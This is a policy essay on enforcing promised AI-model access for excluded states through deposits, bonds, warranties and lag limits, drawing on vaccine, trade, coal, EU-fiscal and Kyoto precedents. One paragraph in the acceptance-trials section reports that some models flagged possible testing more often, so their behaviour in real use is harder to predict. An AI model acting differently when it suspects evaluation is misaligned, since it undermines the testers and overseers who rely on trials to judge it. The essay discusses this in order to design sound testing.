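COVAX, the international scheme that supplied Covid-19 vaccines to poorer countries, relied heavily on donated doses in 2021. That November, COVAX and two African health bodies complained that most donations had come with little notice and a short shelf life. A UNICEF official told the European Parliament that poorer countries had rejected more than 100 million doses in December, mainly because the doses would soon expire. Nigeria destroyed over a million expired AstraZeneca doses that month. Some had reached the country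 only four to six weeks before they expired.

Donors had promised a number of doses, so a dose with a month left before expiry counted the same as one with six. Some doses arrived close to expiry partly because governments had kept them until they were sure their own people wouldn't need them. Some recipients also lacked refrigerators or staff to give the injections. COVAX and the African bodies asked donors to send only doses with at least ten weeks left on arrival. An AI agreement needs a similar rule, because a model that will be obsolete in a month is worth little to a hospital that needs three months to install it.

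### A licence system that almost nobody used

In 2003 members of the World Trade Organization agreed that countries unable to make their own medicines could import copies of patented drugs. A foreign manufacturer would make the copies under a compulsory licence, which permits production without the patent owner's consent. The members later made this system a permanent part of TRIPS, their agreement on intellectual property.

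Only one country has received medicine through it. Rwanda announced in 2007 that it wanted to import an HIV treatment from Apotex, a Canadian company. Canada issued a licence for 15.6 million tablets, and Apotex sent them in two shipments, in 2008 and 2009. Each licence covers a fixed quantity, and the maker has to distinguish its pills or packaging from the original. Apotex said it would not try again unless the process became simpler. In 2021 Bolivia tried to import 15 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine from another Canadian company, which never got a licence.

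Defenders of the system reply that few countries needed it, because they could buy cheap Indian copies of many drugs or negotiate discounts by threatening to issue a licence. That is probably part of the explanation. Still, an incumbent could copy the method by granting access on time and then requiring a separate application for each hospital. The agreement should therefore count users with working access rather than those eligible to apply.

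### Reports of technology transfer

Article 66.2 of TRIPS requires developed countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least-developed countries. Since 2003, developed countries have had to report every year on what they are doing. Suerie Moon, a researcher in global health policy, audited the reports from 1999 to 2007. Of nearly 300 programmes, fewer than a third both involved technology transfer and targeted the least-developed countries. Many of the rest served other developing countries or provided another kind of aid.

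The governments could report such programmes because they had never agreed on what counted as technology transfer, much as climate donors chose their own accounting methods. Some of the programmes may have been useful, and Moon judged them by their descriptions rather than their effects. But a government that has to report has an incentive to find things to list. If incumbents certified their own deliveries, excluded states could expect similar lists of pilot projects and training courses.

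### Acceptance trials by the recipient

A navy usually takes a new ship to sea before accepting it from the builder. An excluded state could likewise try out a model for a few weeks on work from its own hospitals, banks and software companies. It should use ordinary accounts without disclosing which ones, because a developer could give known testers better service. Testing before release isn't enough. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but such tests show what the model can do, not what a British hospital will be allowed to do with it.

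The tasks also have to be new. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who improved her performance rating by giving her students the answers to a state test. A developer can inflate its results by accident in a similar way if its model saw the test questions in training. OpenAI worried about this with Astra, so it built another test from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026.

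Models may behave differently in a trial than in real use. Help Net Security reports that the 5.2 versions of Fable and Mythos said they might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Disguising the trial as ordinary work would help. The developer could also reduce usage limits after the model had passed, so the state should repeat the trial every month without warning.

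The recipient can't be the only judge of the trial, since it may profit if the trial fails. It could choose the tasks, and inspectors whom both sides accept could mark the results.

### Payment retained until performance

Construction clients often hold back 5% or 10% of the price until the builder has fixed the defects. An escrow holder that returns a deposit in monthly parts could do something similar, returning each $4 billion part in proportion to that month's results. If the model were worth 30% of what was promised, the incumbent would get back 30% and lose the other $2.8 billion. With an even chance of enforcement, its expected loss would be $1.4 billion, the same amount it gained from the weakened model.

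Holding back 5%, as is common in construction, would be far too little. Hollow access is also harder to prove than a missed date. If the chance of enforcement fell to a quarter, the holder would have to keep $5.6 billion for that month to remove the gain, which is more than the $4 billion forfeit for delivering nothing. Better measurement would cost an honest incumbent less than such a large penalty.

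### Warranties of continued service

Cloud providers often promise that a service will be available for, say, 99.9% of the month, and credit customers if it isn't. A similar warranty for AI access would address usage limits and the risk that access is later withdrawn, which a one-day trial would miss. It could state how many requests users may make, how quickly the model must answer, and how much notice they must get before it changes or disappears.

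The usual remedy, a credit against the monthly bill, is too small to deter a government that values its lead at $2 billion a month. A developer's warranty might not cover a government order like the one in June 2026, so the incumbent's government should give the warranty too and back it with its own deposit.

Monitoring needs separate terms. In September Anthropic announced a system that will keep monitoring data in cloud storage that the business customer controls, and the customer's staff will do any human review by default. If it works, a warranty could require something similar for foreign ministries and hospitals. That would protect their secrets, but it would mean trusting the excluded state to act on what it found.

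### A limit on how far access may lag

A delivery can match the specification and still be out of date, so the parties could limit the lag, defined as the time since the incumbent's own users first had something better than what the excluded state has now. If those users have nothing better, the lag is zero.

Suppose inspectors give each model 100 tasks and count how many it completes in a working day, with the same speed, filters and usage limits that real users face. Suppose also that the incumbent's own users receive three models in a year.

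| Date of release at home | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A | 50 |
| 1 May | B | 60 |
| 1 September | C | 70 |

The agreement allows a lag of three months, and the inspectors test the excluded state's access on 1 October. If that state has the full version of model B, the incumbent's users have had something better only since 1 September, so the lag is one month and the delivery passes.

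Now suppose the excluded state has a slowed and filtered version of B that completes only 55 tasks. The incumbent's users have had the full version of B, which is better, since 1 May, so the lag is five months. That is two months over the limit, the same as if the incumbent had sent model A. At $4 billion a month, the incumbent would forfeit $8 billion.

A three-month limit may be too long. Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. An excluded state that still had Mythos 5 would have stayed within the limit until 1 December, even though it was two versions behind for the last three weeks. A one-month limit would prevent this, but it would leave little time to fix a flaw.

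Small differences between models are also hard to measure. Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model's score on one science test. If two scores each have a standard error of 4 points, the standard error of their difference is about 5.7 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance. The inspectors would need roughly sixteen times as many tasks to reduce the standard error of each score to 1 point.

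A single score would also hide a missing function, so the parties should measure the lag separately for medicine, coding, cyber defence and any other field that matters to them. They could leave out functions that the incumbent also blocks for its own users. If the incumbent first gave those functions to a few trusted defenders at home, the agreement could allow a short head start, such as a month, before the lag began to count.

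The hardest models to count are those that the incumbent never releases. A developer may use a new model internally for months, and an army may never admit to having one. Inspectors can buy access to a public service, but they would need the incumbent's cooperation to find unreleased models. The incumbent could also meet the limit by releasing models more slowly at home. That would at least hurt its own companies, but it would not help the excluded state if the best models were being used in secret.

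## Making developers post the collateral

The incumbent's government may promise access, but the developer sets the usage limits, decides which model answers a request and knows what it has not yet released. An agreement could therefore require the developer to post its own bond.

A company is easier to sue than a state. It has no sovereign immunity, and more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which obliges their courts to enforce arbitration awards made abroad. An excluded state that won an award could collect it from the developer's bank accounts and subsidiaries in any of those countries. A state with a large market, or a bloc of states with smaller ones, could refuse to let a developer sell there without posting a bond, or the incumbent could make the bond a condition of the developer's licence at home.

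Deterring a developer should take much less money than deterring its government. Suppose a developer gains $0.3 billion a month (an invented figure) by keeping scarce chips for its home customers instead of serving the excluded states. With a 90% chance of enforcement, a forfeit of $0.33 billion a month removes that gain, and an $8 billion bond covers two years of forfeits. Deterring the government took $53 billion in the earlier example, at the same chance of enforcement. An $8 billion bond can therefore stop a developer from stalling for commercial reasons, but not a government that wants to keep a military lead.

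### Cash, guarantees and shares

A developer doesn't have to hand over $8 billion in cash.

| Instrument | Who pays out | Who finally bears the loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | Escrow holder | Developer | Ties up the developer's money |
| Surety bond | Insurer | Developer, unless it is insolvent | The insurer can contest the claim |
| Standby letter of credit | Bank | Developer, unless it is insolvent | Easy to draw on without good cause |
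| Pledged shares | Holder of the shares | Shareholders | The shares may fall when the developer defaults |

A surety bond is an insurer's promise to pay if the developer defaults. Unlike with ordinary insurance, the insurer can then recover the money from the developer. Building contractors often pay a premium of 1% to 3% of the bond's value. At 2%, an $8 billion bond would cost the developer $160 million a year. Several insurers would probably have to share a bond that large, and they might ask for collateral. They would investigate before paying and could raise any defence the developer had, so an excluded state might wait a year or more for its money.

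A bank that issues a standby letter of credit has to pay as soon as it receives the agreed documents, such as an inspectors' certificate that access is late. Unless there is fraud, it has to pay even if the developer had an excuse. The developer has to reimburse the bank and argue its case later, so it gains nothing by dragging out the dispute. For promised access, a letter of credit is usually better than a surety bond, provided that the inspectors, not the excluded state, issue the certificate.

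Founders could also pledge their own shares, which would put the loss on the people who decide when to deliver. If the company instead issued new shares as collateral, a default would dilute every shareholder's holding. But a developer's share price would probably fall as soon as it lost its foreign customers, so the pledged shares should initially be worth much more than the forfeit.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

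The cheapest arrangement for a developer would be to pledge nothing and promise to pay if it defaults. American coal companies have used such promises, with poor results. Since 1977, US law has required them to post a bond before they start mining, so that regulators can restore the land if the companies don't. The law also lets states accept a financially strong company's own guarantee in place of outside money, which is known as self-bonding.

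In May 2015 Wyoming told Alpha Natural Resources that it no longer qualified for self-bonding and gave it 90 days to replace $411 million of self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August, before the 90 days were up. Arch Coal followed in January 2016 and Peabody Energy, the country's largest coal producer, in April. Wyoming settled for a priority claim of up to $61 million on Alpha's assets, about 15% of the $411 million, and made a similar deal with Arch. Wyoming could have tried to close the mines because they lacked a bond, but the state would have lost jobs and tax revenue.

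Taxpayers avoided the worst outcome because all three companies came out of bankruptcy, and they or their successors replaced the self-bonds with outside guarantees. But for many months, Wyoming held promises from companies that could not pay their other debts. Coal prices had fallen for the whole industry, so the self-bonds weakened together. Frontier developers face a similar risk because they depend on the same chip suppliers and many of the same investors. A developer that ran short of money would also be likely to deliver late and default on its guarantee at the same time.

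A developer that is stalling for advantage may be solvent, but a self-bond still fails because the excluded state has to sue for the money.

### Company pledges without a bond

AI companies have already publicly promised to share benefits and restrain themselves. Dennis and colleagues point out that "broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's charter. But none of the promises below let an outsider claim money if the company broke it.

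In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which a company commits in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. In their illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on annual profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company that earned $200 billion would owe $0.8 billion, while one that earned $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion. They argued that companies might sign because the promise costs little unless they make extreme profits, and it would win goodwill from employees, governments and the public. No leading developer has publicly signed one.

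OpenAI adopted something similar in 2019, when it set up a profit-making arm and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI removed the caps in a restructuring completed in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the capped structure had made sense when one AI developer seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors. The company also needed to raise a lot of money, and SoftBank, its largest new investor, could have invested much less if the restructuring had failed.

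On paper, the nonprofit had a strong claim to the profits above the cap, but its board also controlled the company that would have owed the money. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the restructuring and obtained some conditions. Foreign governments had no say in it, although people abroad were also supposed to benefit.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause developing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

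Competition made both promises harder to keep than they had first seemed. A bond would have discouraged abandoning them, which might have been a mistake in Anthropic's case if its argument is right. Developers could avoid this problem by posting bonds together and getting them all back if a major rival refuses to join, as in Gerber and Wichardt's scheme for countries.

These cases suggest that an excluded state should not rely on a company's charter or policy, which the company can rewrite. They don't show that developers would often delay access. A developer normally wants foreign customers, so a promise of access should be easier to keep than a promise to pause.

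### Vaccine makers and the influenza framework

The closest precedent for binding companies directly comes from the World Health Organization (WHO). Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird-flu virus to the WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Poorer countries were supplying the viruses but could not count on getting the vaccines. In 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which requires companies that receive these viruses from the WHO's laboratory network to sign a contract to share benefits.

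The WHO's model contract offers vaccine and antiviral makers six options, of which they must accept at least two:

- donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it
- reserve at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments
- reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices
- license their technology to makers in developing countries on fair terms
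- license it without royalties

The 10% figures are negotiable between 5% and 20%. Disputes go to binding arbitration. The model contract requires no deposit and sets no penalty, and it leaves liability and force majeure (events that excuse a party from performing) for the parties to negotiate.

Rawlings, Kim and Huvos (2026), in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*, count 17 vaccine makers that have signed. They would make an estimated 87% of the world's pandemic influenza vaccine and have promised the WHO about 11% of expected world output, roughly an eighth of their own. In the best case that comes to 940 million doses in the first year, enough for 470 million people at two doses each. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists slightly fewer manufacturers and 76 research institutions, 29 of which offered to share benefits although they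 don't have to.

The companies also pay the WHO every year towards preparedness. These payments have raised more than $350 million, according to Rawlings and colleagues. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* describes them as not obligatory, although most manufacturers pay.

Promising a share of production is a good way to prevent delay. A company that must give the WHO 10% of its doses as it makes them cannot supply its home market first and the WHO a year later. A developer could likewise promise excluded states 10% of the computing capacity that runs each new model, starting on the day the model goes on sale at home. The parties wouldn't need to predict a release date, and the promise would cover models not yet designed.

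Rawlings and colleagues, who work for the WHO, think the framework would have made the response to Covid-19 fairer if that pandemic had been influenza. This is untested, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. Manufacturers may also have made competing promises. Fierce Pharma's *With an eye on future pandemics* reports that GSK has promised pandemic vaccine to the United States, Canada and a group of European countries as well as to the WHO. A developer short of chips could face the same conflict, so its contract should specify whose share it cuts first.

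Companies sign because they need viruses from the WHO's network. The WHO has less leverage if they can work from a virus's genetic sequence instead. *Navigating the policy landscape* explains that the framework does not define sequence data as biological material, so the data isn't shared under the same contracts. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* also reports doubts about whether the WHO has as much bargaining power with manufacturers as its members had hoped. Excluded states would need leverage that AI developers can't get around so easily, most likely access to their own markets.

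### The unfinished pathogen annex

Governments are now trying to extend this kind of bargain to other diseases. The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025) sets a target for participating manufacturers to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them in a pandemic emergency. Under legally binding contracts, they would donate at least 10% of production and offer the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. But the agreement left the detailed rules on sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex that governments have not finished.

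The main dispute is over how much the annex should settle in advance. In December 2025 more than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts, according to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that rigid terms from the first stage could slow research, burden small companies and drive users out of the system. Under a competing approach, the annex would set binding minimum requirements and the WHO would negotiate each contract. On 22 May 2026 governments gave themselves another year and expressly included the contracts in the negotiators' mandate.

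When talks resumed in September, nearly every regional group that spoke asked for standard contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). The EU's chief negotiator had criticised this as a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that "there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

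The ninth round ended in November with "significant progress" but no final text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds are due between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for finishing.

Developing countries are sensible to insist on contracts after Covid-19, but such terms can take a long time to negotiate even when companies only have to promise a share of output, not post money. An AI agreement could answer part of the EU's objection by requiring bonds only from developers above a certain revenue, since a small company that adapts someone else's model has little frontier access to withhold.

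### When the government forbids delivery

A developer can post a bond, prepare the servers and still be unable to deliver because its government forbids the export, as Anthropic found in June 2026. Rawlings and colleagues acknowledge that the vaccine contracts are also subject to national customs and export rules, so a government could keep vaccine at home by preventing a willing manufacturer from honouring its contract.

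Governments blocked vaccine exports during Covid-19. The Serum Institute of India was meant to be a major supplier of COVAX, but Indian export restrictions in 2021 stopped its deliveries for months. Italy blocked a shipment of about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia that March. The Pandemic Agreement doesn't forbid such measures. It recognises the importance of keeping emergency trade measures "targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary", and the future system is meant to facilitate exports.

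Bown (2023) reviewed vaccine export restrictions in the United States, India and the European Union, and proposed an agreement to coordinate subsidies along the supply chain when inputs run short. More supply would give governments less reason to hoard. Such an agreement might work for a government that holds back AI access because it is worried about a shortage of chips, but not for one that wants to keep its lead.

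If the developer's bond pays out whatever the cause of the delay, the developer has a strong reason to lobby its government against delay. But it would be risking its money on a decision it doesn't make, and few developers would sign if the bond were large enough to matter to the government. The government might also order the bank not to pay, so the bank, like an escrow holder, should be beyond the incumbent's reach.

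Most developers would ask for a force majeure clause that excuses delays caused by government orders. Such a clause can excuse even a state-owned company when its own government blocks delivery. After a bad harvest in 1974, Poland banned sugar exports, and Rolimpex, a state trading company, failed to deliver sugar it had sold to Czarnikow, a London trader. The contract excused the seller if government intervention beyond its control prevented delivery. In 1978 the House of Lords ruled for Rolimpex because it was sufficiently independent of the government and had not induced the ban. The contract also made Rolimpex responsible for getting an export licence, but the judges did not read this as a guarantee that the licence would remain in force.

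With a clause like that, the developer's bond gives no protection against a government that stalls. The clause also invites collusion, since a developer that doesn't want to deliver can encourage its government to forbid the delivery. The parties could narrow the clause by requiring the developer to show that it applied for its licences on time, opposed the order and delivered whatever the order still allowed. They could also end the excuse after 60 days. A tribunal could check the licence applications, but it would rarely learn what a company's executives had said to a minister in private.

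**State counter-guarantees.** The government could instead promise to reimburse the developer for any forfeit that the government's order caused. The excluded state would collect from a bank under the developer's letter of credit, and the developer would claim the money from its own government in domestic courts, so the government that gave the order would bear the cost.

In the United States the promise would need careful wording. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a man for the late delivery of silk he had bought from the government, because a general embargo on shipping silk by rail had caused the delay. The court held that the government is not liable as a contractor for its public and general acts as a sovereign. But in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) it held the government liable to savings institutions after Congress abolished the favourable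 accounting treatment they had been promised for taking over failing ones. A counter-guarantee should therefore state that the government accepts the risk of its own later orders and laws. Congress would also have to authorise the money, because American officials generally can't make open-ended promises to cover a company's losses.

A developer that expects full reimbursement has no reason to resist an order and may welcome one. The government could reimburse only 80%, so the developer would still lose something.

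**Political-risk insurance.** Insurers already cover companies against losses from embargoes and cancelled licences. UK Export Finance, the British government's export credit agency, insures exporters against having a bond called unfairly or because of political events. A developer could similarly insure its bond against an order from its own government. If the insurer expected a one-in-ten chance each year of an order that cost $20 billion in forfeits, it would have to charge more than $2 billion a year. The premium would give the excluded states a public estimate of how likely the government was to stall. However, a single order could hit every developer in the country at once, and insurers dislike risks they can't spread.

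Private insurance weakens the incentive more than a counter-guarantee does. The developer has less reason to lobby, and the government can block delivery knowing that insurers, perhaps foreign ones, will pay. The table compares the arrangements when a government order delays delivery by one month and the forfeit is $4 billion. It assumes that everyone pays what they owe and that the government ignores its developer's losses.

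| Arrangement | Developer's loss ($bn) | Government's loss ($bn) | Paid out under the bond ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No excuse for government orders | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Force majeure clause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full counter-guarantee | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Counter-guarantee of 80% | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Private insurance for 80% | 0.8 plus premiums | 0 | 4 |

Only the two counter-guarantees cost the government more than the $2 billion it gains from the delay. They depend on courts being willing to rule against the government, and a Chinese developer could hardly count on that. A government deposit held abroad would be safer for that developer.

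The simplest arrangement may be two bonds, one posted by the developer to cover its own delays and one posted by the government to cover delays it orders. To keep each from blaming the other, the holder could draw on the developer's bond first and move the loss to the government's bond once the developer produced the order. A developer under a secret order might be unable to produce it, so the government should agree in advance to let inspectors see such orders in confidence. If the government then refused to let them see an order, its bond should cover the loss.

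## When penalties are waived or outgrown

A bond deters delay only if someone will want to collect it and the incumbent will still care about losing it. The excluded states may waive the penalty because they would rather have the model late than not at all. AI may also make the incumbent so rich and powerful that it no longer cares about losing a sum that looked enormous at signing.

### Why the victims may let the debtor off

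Suppose, using invented figures, that an incumbent has deposited $20 billion and could gain $12 billion by delivering six months late. If it misses the date, the excluded states can take the deposit or waive the penalty in return for late delivery. If they take the deposit, they receive 40% and a charity gets the rest. The incumbent then has no deposit left to lose, so it cancels the access, and the states drop their restrictions.

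| Outcome | Incumbent ($bn) | Excluded states ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery on time | 0 | 20 |
| Delivery six months late, deposit waived | +12 | 15 |
| Deposit forfeited, access cancelled | −8 | 8 |

Once the date has passed, the states get 15 if they waive the penalty and 8 if they enforce it, so they waive it. The incumbent can foresee this, so it delays even though its deposit is larger than its gain from delaying.

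A larger deposit is of limited help because the incumbent can pay the states not to enforce the penalty. If the deposit were $50 billion, enforcing would bring the states $20 billion. The incumbent could offer them late access, worth $15 billion, plus a little over $5 billion in cash, and end up almost $7 billion ahead. Such a settlement would cost the incumbent more than it gains only if the deposit exceeded $67.5 billion.

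The larger the charity's share, the larger the deposit must be. If the states received the whole deposit, anything above $27 billion would be enough. If the charity received all of it and the states could still waive it, no deposit would be large enough, because the states would get nothing by enforcing. Giving the charity a share therefore stops excluded states from contriving a default, but also makes it cheaper to persuade them not to enforce the penalty for a real one.

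States might enforce a penalty at a loss if the incumbent owed them more models later and they wanted it to take the next deadline seriously. But parties waiting for something valuable often give way. Libya extended its deadline when the United States was late in lifting sanctions, and the World Bank released some of Chad's frozen oil money within four months.

### Fines of zero

Members of the European Union have promised to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. If a government breaks this limit, the European Commission recommends a series of steps that can end in a fine, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, decides on each one.

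France and Germany had been over the limit since 2002. In November 2003 the Commission asked the Council to find that neither had done enough and to move both a step closer to sanctions. The proposals did not get the required majority of ministers' votes. The same day the Council adopted conclusions that suspended both procedures, relying on the two governments' commitments to improve.

The Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice annulled the conclusions because the Council could not rewrite the procedure in this way (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004). But the Court could not undo the failed vote, because when the Council does not reach a majority, there is no decision to annul and the procedure can stop. Ministers could therefore waive the penalty by doing nothing, provided they did not put the waiver in writing. The German finance ministry welcomed the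 ruling, and its spokesman said in DW's *Germany Welcomes Court Ruling* (2004) that there was "no automatism in the deficit procedures".

In 2011 the EU tried to make fines more automatic for countries that use the euro. A fine recommended by the Commission would now take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it within ten days. The Iran snapback was hard to block because it reversed the default in the same way.

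The new rule was tested in July 2016, when the Council found that neither Spain nor Portugal had taken effective action. That finding triggered sanctions of up to 0.2% of GDP (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Excessive deficit procedure*, 2016), or about €2 billion for Spain. Both governments asked for a fine of zero. According to the text on Portugal's fine in EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, no exceptional economic circumstances justified a reduction. The text then cites Portugal's reforms and its promise to correct the deficit that year. The Commission recommended zero for both countries. The Council agreed on 8 August and gave Spain two more years and Portugal one. Its president wrote that member states did not want to reverse the Commission's proposals, according to Agence Europe's *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal*.

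So the trigger worked as designed, but someone still had to set the amount. The reform had moved that decision from the ministers to the Commission, which turned out to be no more willing than they were to start a dispute.

There was a reasonable case for leniency. A fine would have enlarged the deficits it was meant to reduce, and both countries got below 3% by their new deadlines, so the other members got what they wanted, but later. An excluded state that waives a forfeit and eventually gets its model might say the same, but it would have lost much more in the meantime, because a model, unlike a budget cut, can be obsolete by the time it arrives.

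No government has yet paid a fine for an excessive deficit. Ten countries were in the excessive deficit procedure in June 2026, and the Commission saw no reason to take nine of them to the next stage, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*. Romania, which has been in the procedure since 2020, was one of the nine. In June 2025 the Council found that Romania was not doing enough, which made it possible to suspend its EU funds. Ernst (2026) reports in *European Commission says Romania has taken effective action on excessive deficit* that the Commission was satisfied a year later. The threat to withhold money that Romania was already expecting may have worked better than the threat of a fine.

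### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the following period, plus 30%, and could not sell emission allowances in the meantime. The extra 30% works like interest on a loan, at about 5.4% a year over five years. A government that expected to be out of office before the excess had to be made up could easily accept that rate.

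The penalty also depended on a following period, whose limits each country had to negotiate and accept. A country in breach could ask for a looser limit to cancel out its penalty, or refuse any limit. Japan, Russia and New Zealand, which owed no penalty, showed how easy it was to refuse by declining targets for the second period. The amendment that created those targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

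Canada left the Kyoto Protocol. It had promised to bring emissions 6% below their 1990 level, and by 2011 they were far above that level. The environment minister said that meeting the target would mean sending about C$14 billion abroad. Canada gave notice that December, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, sixteen days before the first commitment period ended and before anyone had ruled on whether it was in breach.

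An incumbent could escape an access agreement in the same way if the penalties were larger duties later on. A deposit is harder to escape, provided the agreement treats withdrawal as a default and the money stays with the holder during the notice period.

### Making a waiver harder

If the escrow holder pays out automatically when no certificate arrives, the incumbent cannot escape the penalty because of a failed vote. The agreement should also fix the amount, so that the fine cannot be set at zero.

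But the parties to a contract can always change it, so the excluded states and the incumbent could jointly tell the holder not to pay. It would partly solve this if the holder paid out each month's forfeit within a day or two, because the parties could then bargain only over the months still to come.

Patell and Guest discuss whether to allow an override in a much harsher device, which would automatically lock or destroy important American assets if the United States launched a first strike. They warn that a powerful state might use the override to escape punishment, but that without one, a false alarm could be disastrous. A false report that a model was late would cost only money, which the beneficiaries could be made to return, so an access agreement can more easily do without an override.

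Splitting the deposit among many beneficiaries can make a waiver harder to get, but the incumbent can get around this by offering late access only to states that waive. Suppose twenty states each have a right to $0.4 billion of the $20 billion deposit. If nineteen waive and the incumbent then delivers to everyone, the twentieth gets both the model and the money. Each state has a reason to hold out, so the incumbent may be unable to get a waiver at all. If only states that waive get late access, however, they would all accept, because that access is worth $0.75 billion to each of them, more than the $0.4 billion they give up.

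A beneficiary that has no use for the model is harder to buy off. If the charity in the example holds its own claim to 60% of the deposit, and no state can waive that claim, the incumbent loses $12 billion whatever the states do. That loss cancels its gain, so a slightly larger deposit would deter the delay.

Such claimants can be stubborn, as Argentina found after it defaulted on its bonds in 2001. About 93% of the bondholders, by value, eventually accepted new bonds worth much less. The rest sued in the United States, where a court stopped Argentina from paying the bondholders who had accepted until it had dealt with the holdouts. In 2016 the largest holdouts settled for 75% of what they claimed. They had to pursue the money for years, whereas a charity would only have to refuse to give up its claim to money the holder already had.

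But stubborn claimants will also refuse to forgive an honest delay. The incumbent must therefore be able to get an extension from the tribunal before the deadline, when nobody yet has a claim to give up.

### A rising power's promise

The penalty may no longer deter even if the excluded states insist on it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. The penalty has to matter to the United States after it has much more powerful AI. The deposit must still be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise, which is now whatever an aggressive government could get by exploiting its new power.

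The underlying argument comes from research on the causes of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains how two states might fight even though they understand each other perfectly and would both prefer a peaceful bargain. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to demand more later. The declining state may then attack early, for fear of the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger.

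In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. In an invented example, two states have 10 to divide in each of two years. If they fight now, the declining state can expect 12 of the total 20 and the rising state 4, while the fighting destroys the other 4. Both would do better if they didn't fight and the declining state received 6.5 each year. But by the second year the rising state will be strong enough to secure 9 of that year's 10, so it can credibly promise only 1. Even if it gives up everything in the first year, it can offer only 11, less than the 12 the declining state expects from fighting, so the declining state fights. The rising state's position improves by 5, which is more than the 4 they would save by not fighting.

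An excluded state is in the same position as the declining state, except that its alternative is usually to keep building its own AI rather than to start a war. It is worse off in one respect, because the agreement itself speeds up its decline. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use the advantage to press for more, and their refusal led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid. A government that dismantles its AI programme likewise has less to bargain with the next time the incumbent asks for something.

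### A gain that doubles every six months

In the earlier examples, the incumbent gained a constant $2 billion from each month of delay and had an even chance of paying, so a deposit of $96 billion covered 24 months of delay. Suppose instead that the gain starts at $2 billion a month and doubles every six months.

| Months | Gain from delay ($bn) | Forfeit needed ($bn) | Forfeit needed if the gain were constant ($bn) |
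|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 17 | 35 | 24 |
| 7–12 | 35 | 69 | 24 |
| 13–18 | 69 | 139 | 24 |
| 19–24 | 139 | 277 | 24 |
| Total | 260 | 520 | 96 |

The incumbent now needs about $520 billion at stake, and more than half of that covers the last six months. If the forfeits kept pace with the gain from delay, a deposit of $96 billion would run out after eleven and a half months, when delay was becoming very profitable.

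The chance of enforcement may fall at the same time, since fewer banks and tribunals will defy a government as it grows stronger. If that chance dropped to a quarter in the second year, the stake would have to be about $935 billion.

A doubling time of six months is not fast compared with the AI industry's recent revenue growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its recent monthly revenue scaled up to a year) was reportedly about $9 billion at the end of 2025. By the end of July 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to a source quoted by Reuters. A $9 billion bond would have equalled a year's revenue at the first date but about seven weeks' revenue at the second. This is only an illustration, because one company's revenue does not measure what a government gains by withholding a model, and no company can grow sevenfold every seven months for long.

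### Changing intentions and stolen deposits

The government that must keep the promise may also have different goals from the one that made it. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Officials leave, and those who stay may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In their model, a rival refrains from a preventive attack only if the chance of a restrained government turning aggressive is no greater than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it will tolerate a chance of up to 20%.

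A deposit still binds the next government, but the parties have to set its size with that government in mind. If a successor might value delay at $8 billion a month instead of $2 billion, the deposit must be four times as large to deter the successor from delaying.

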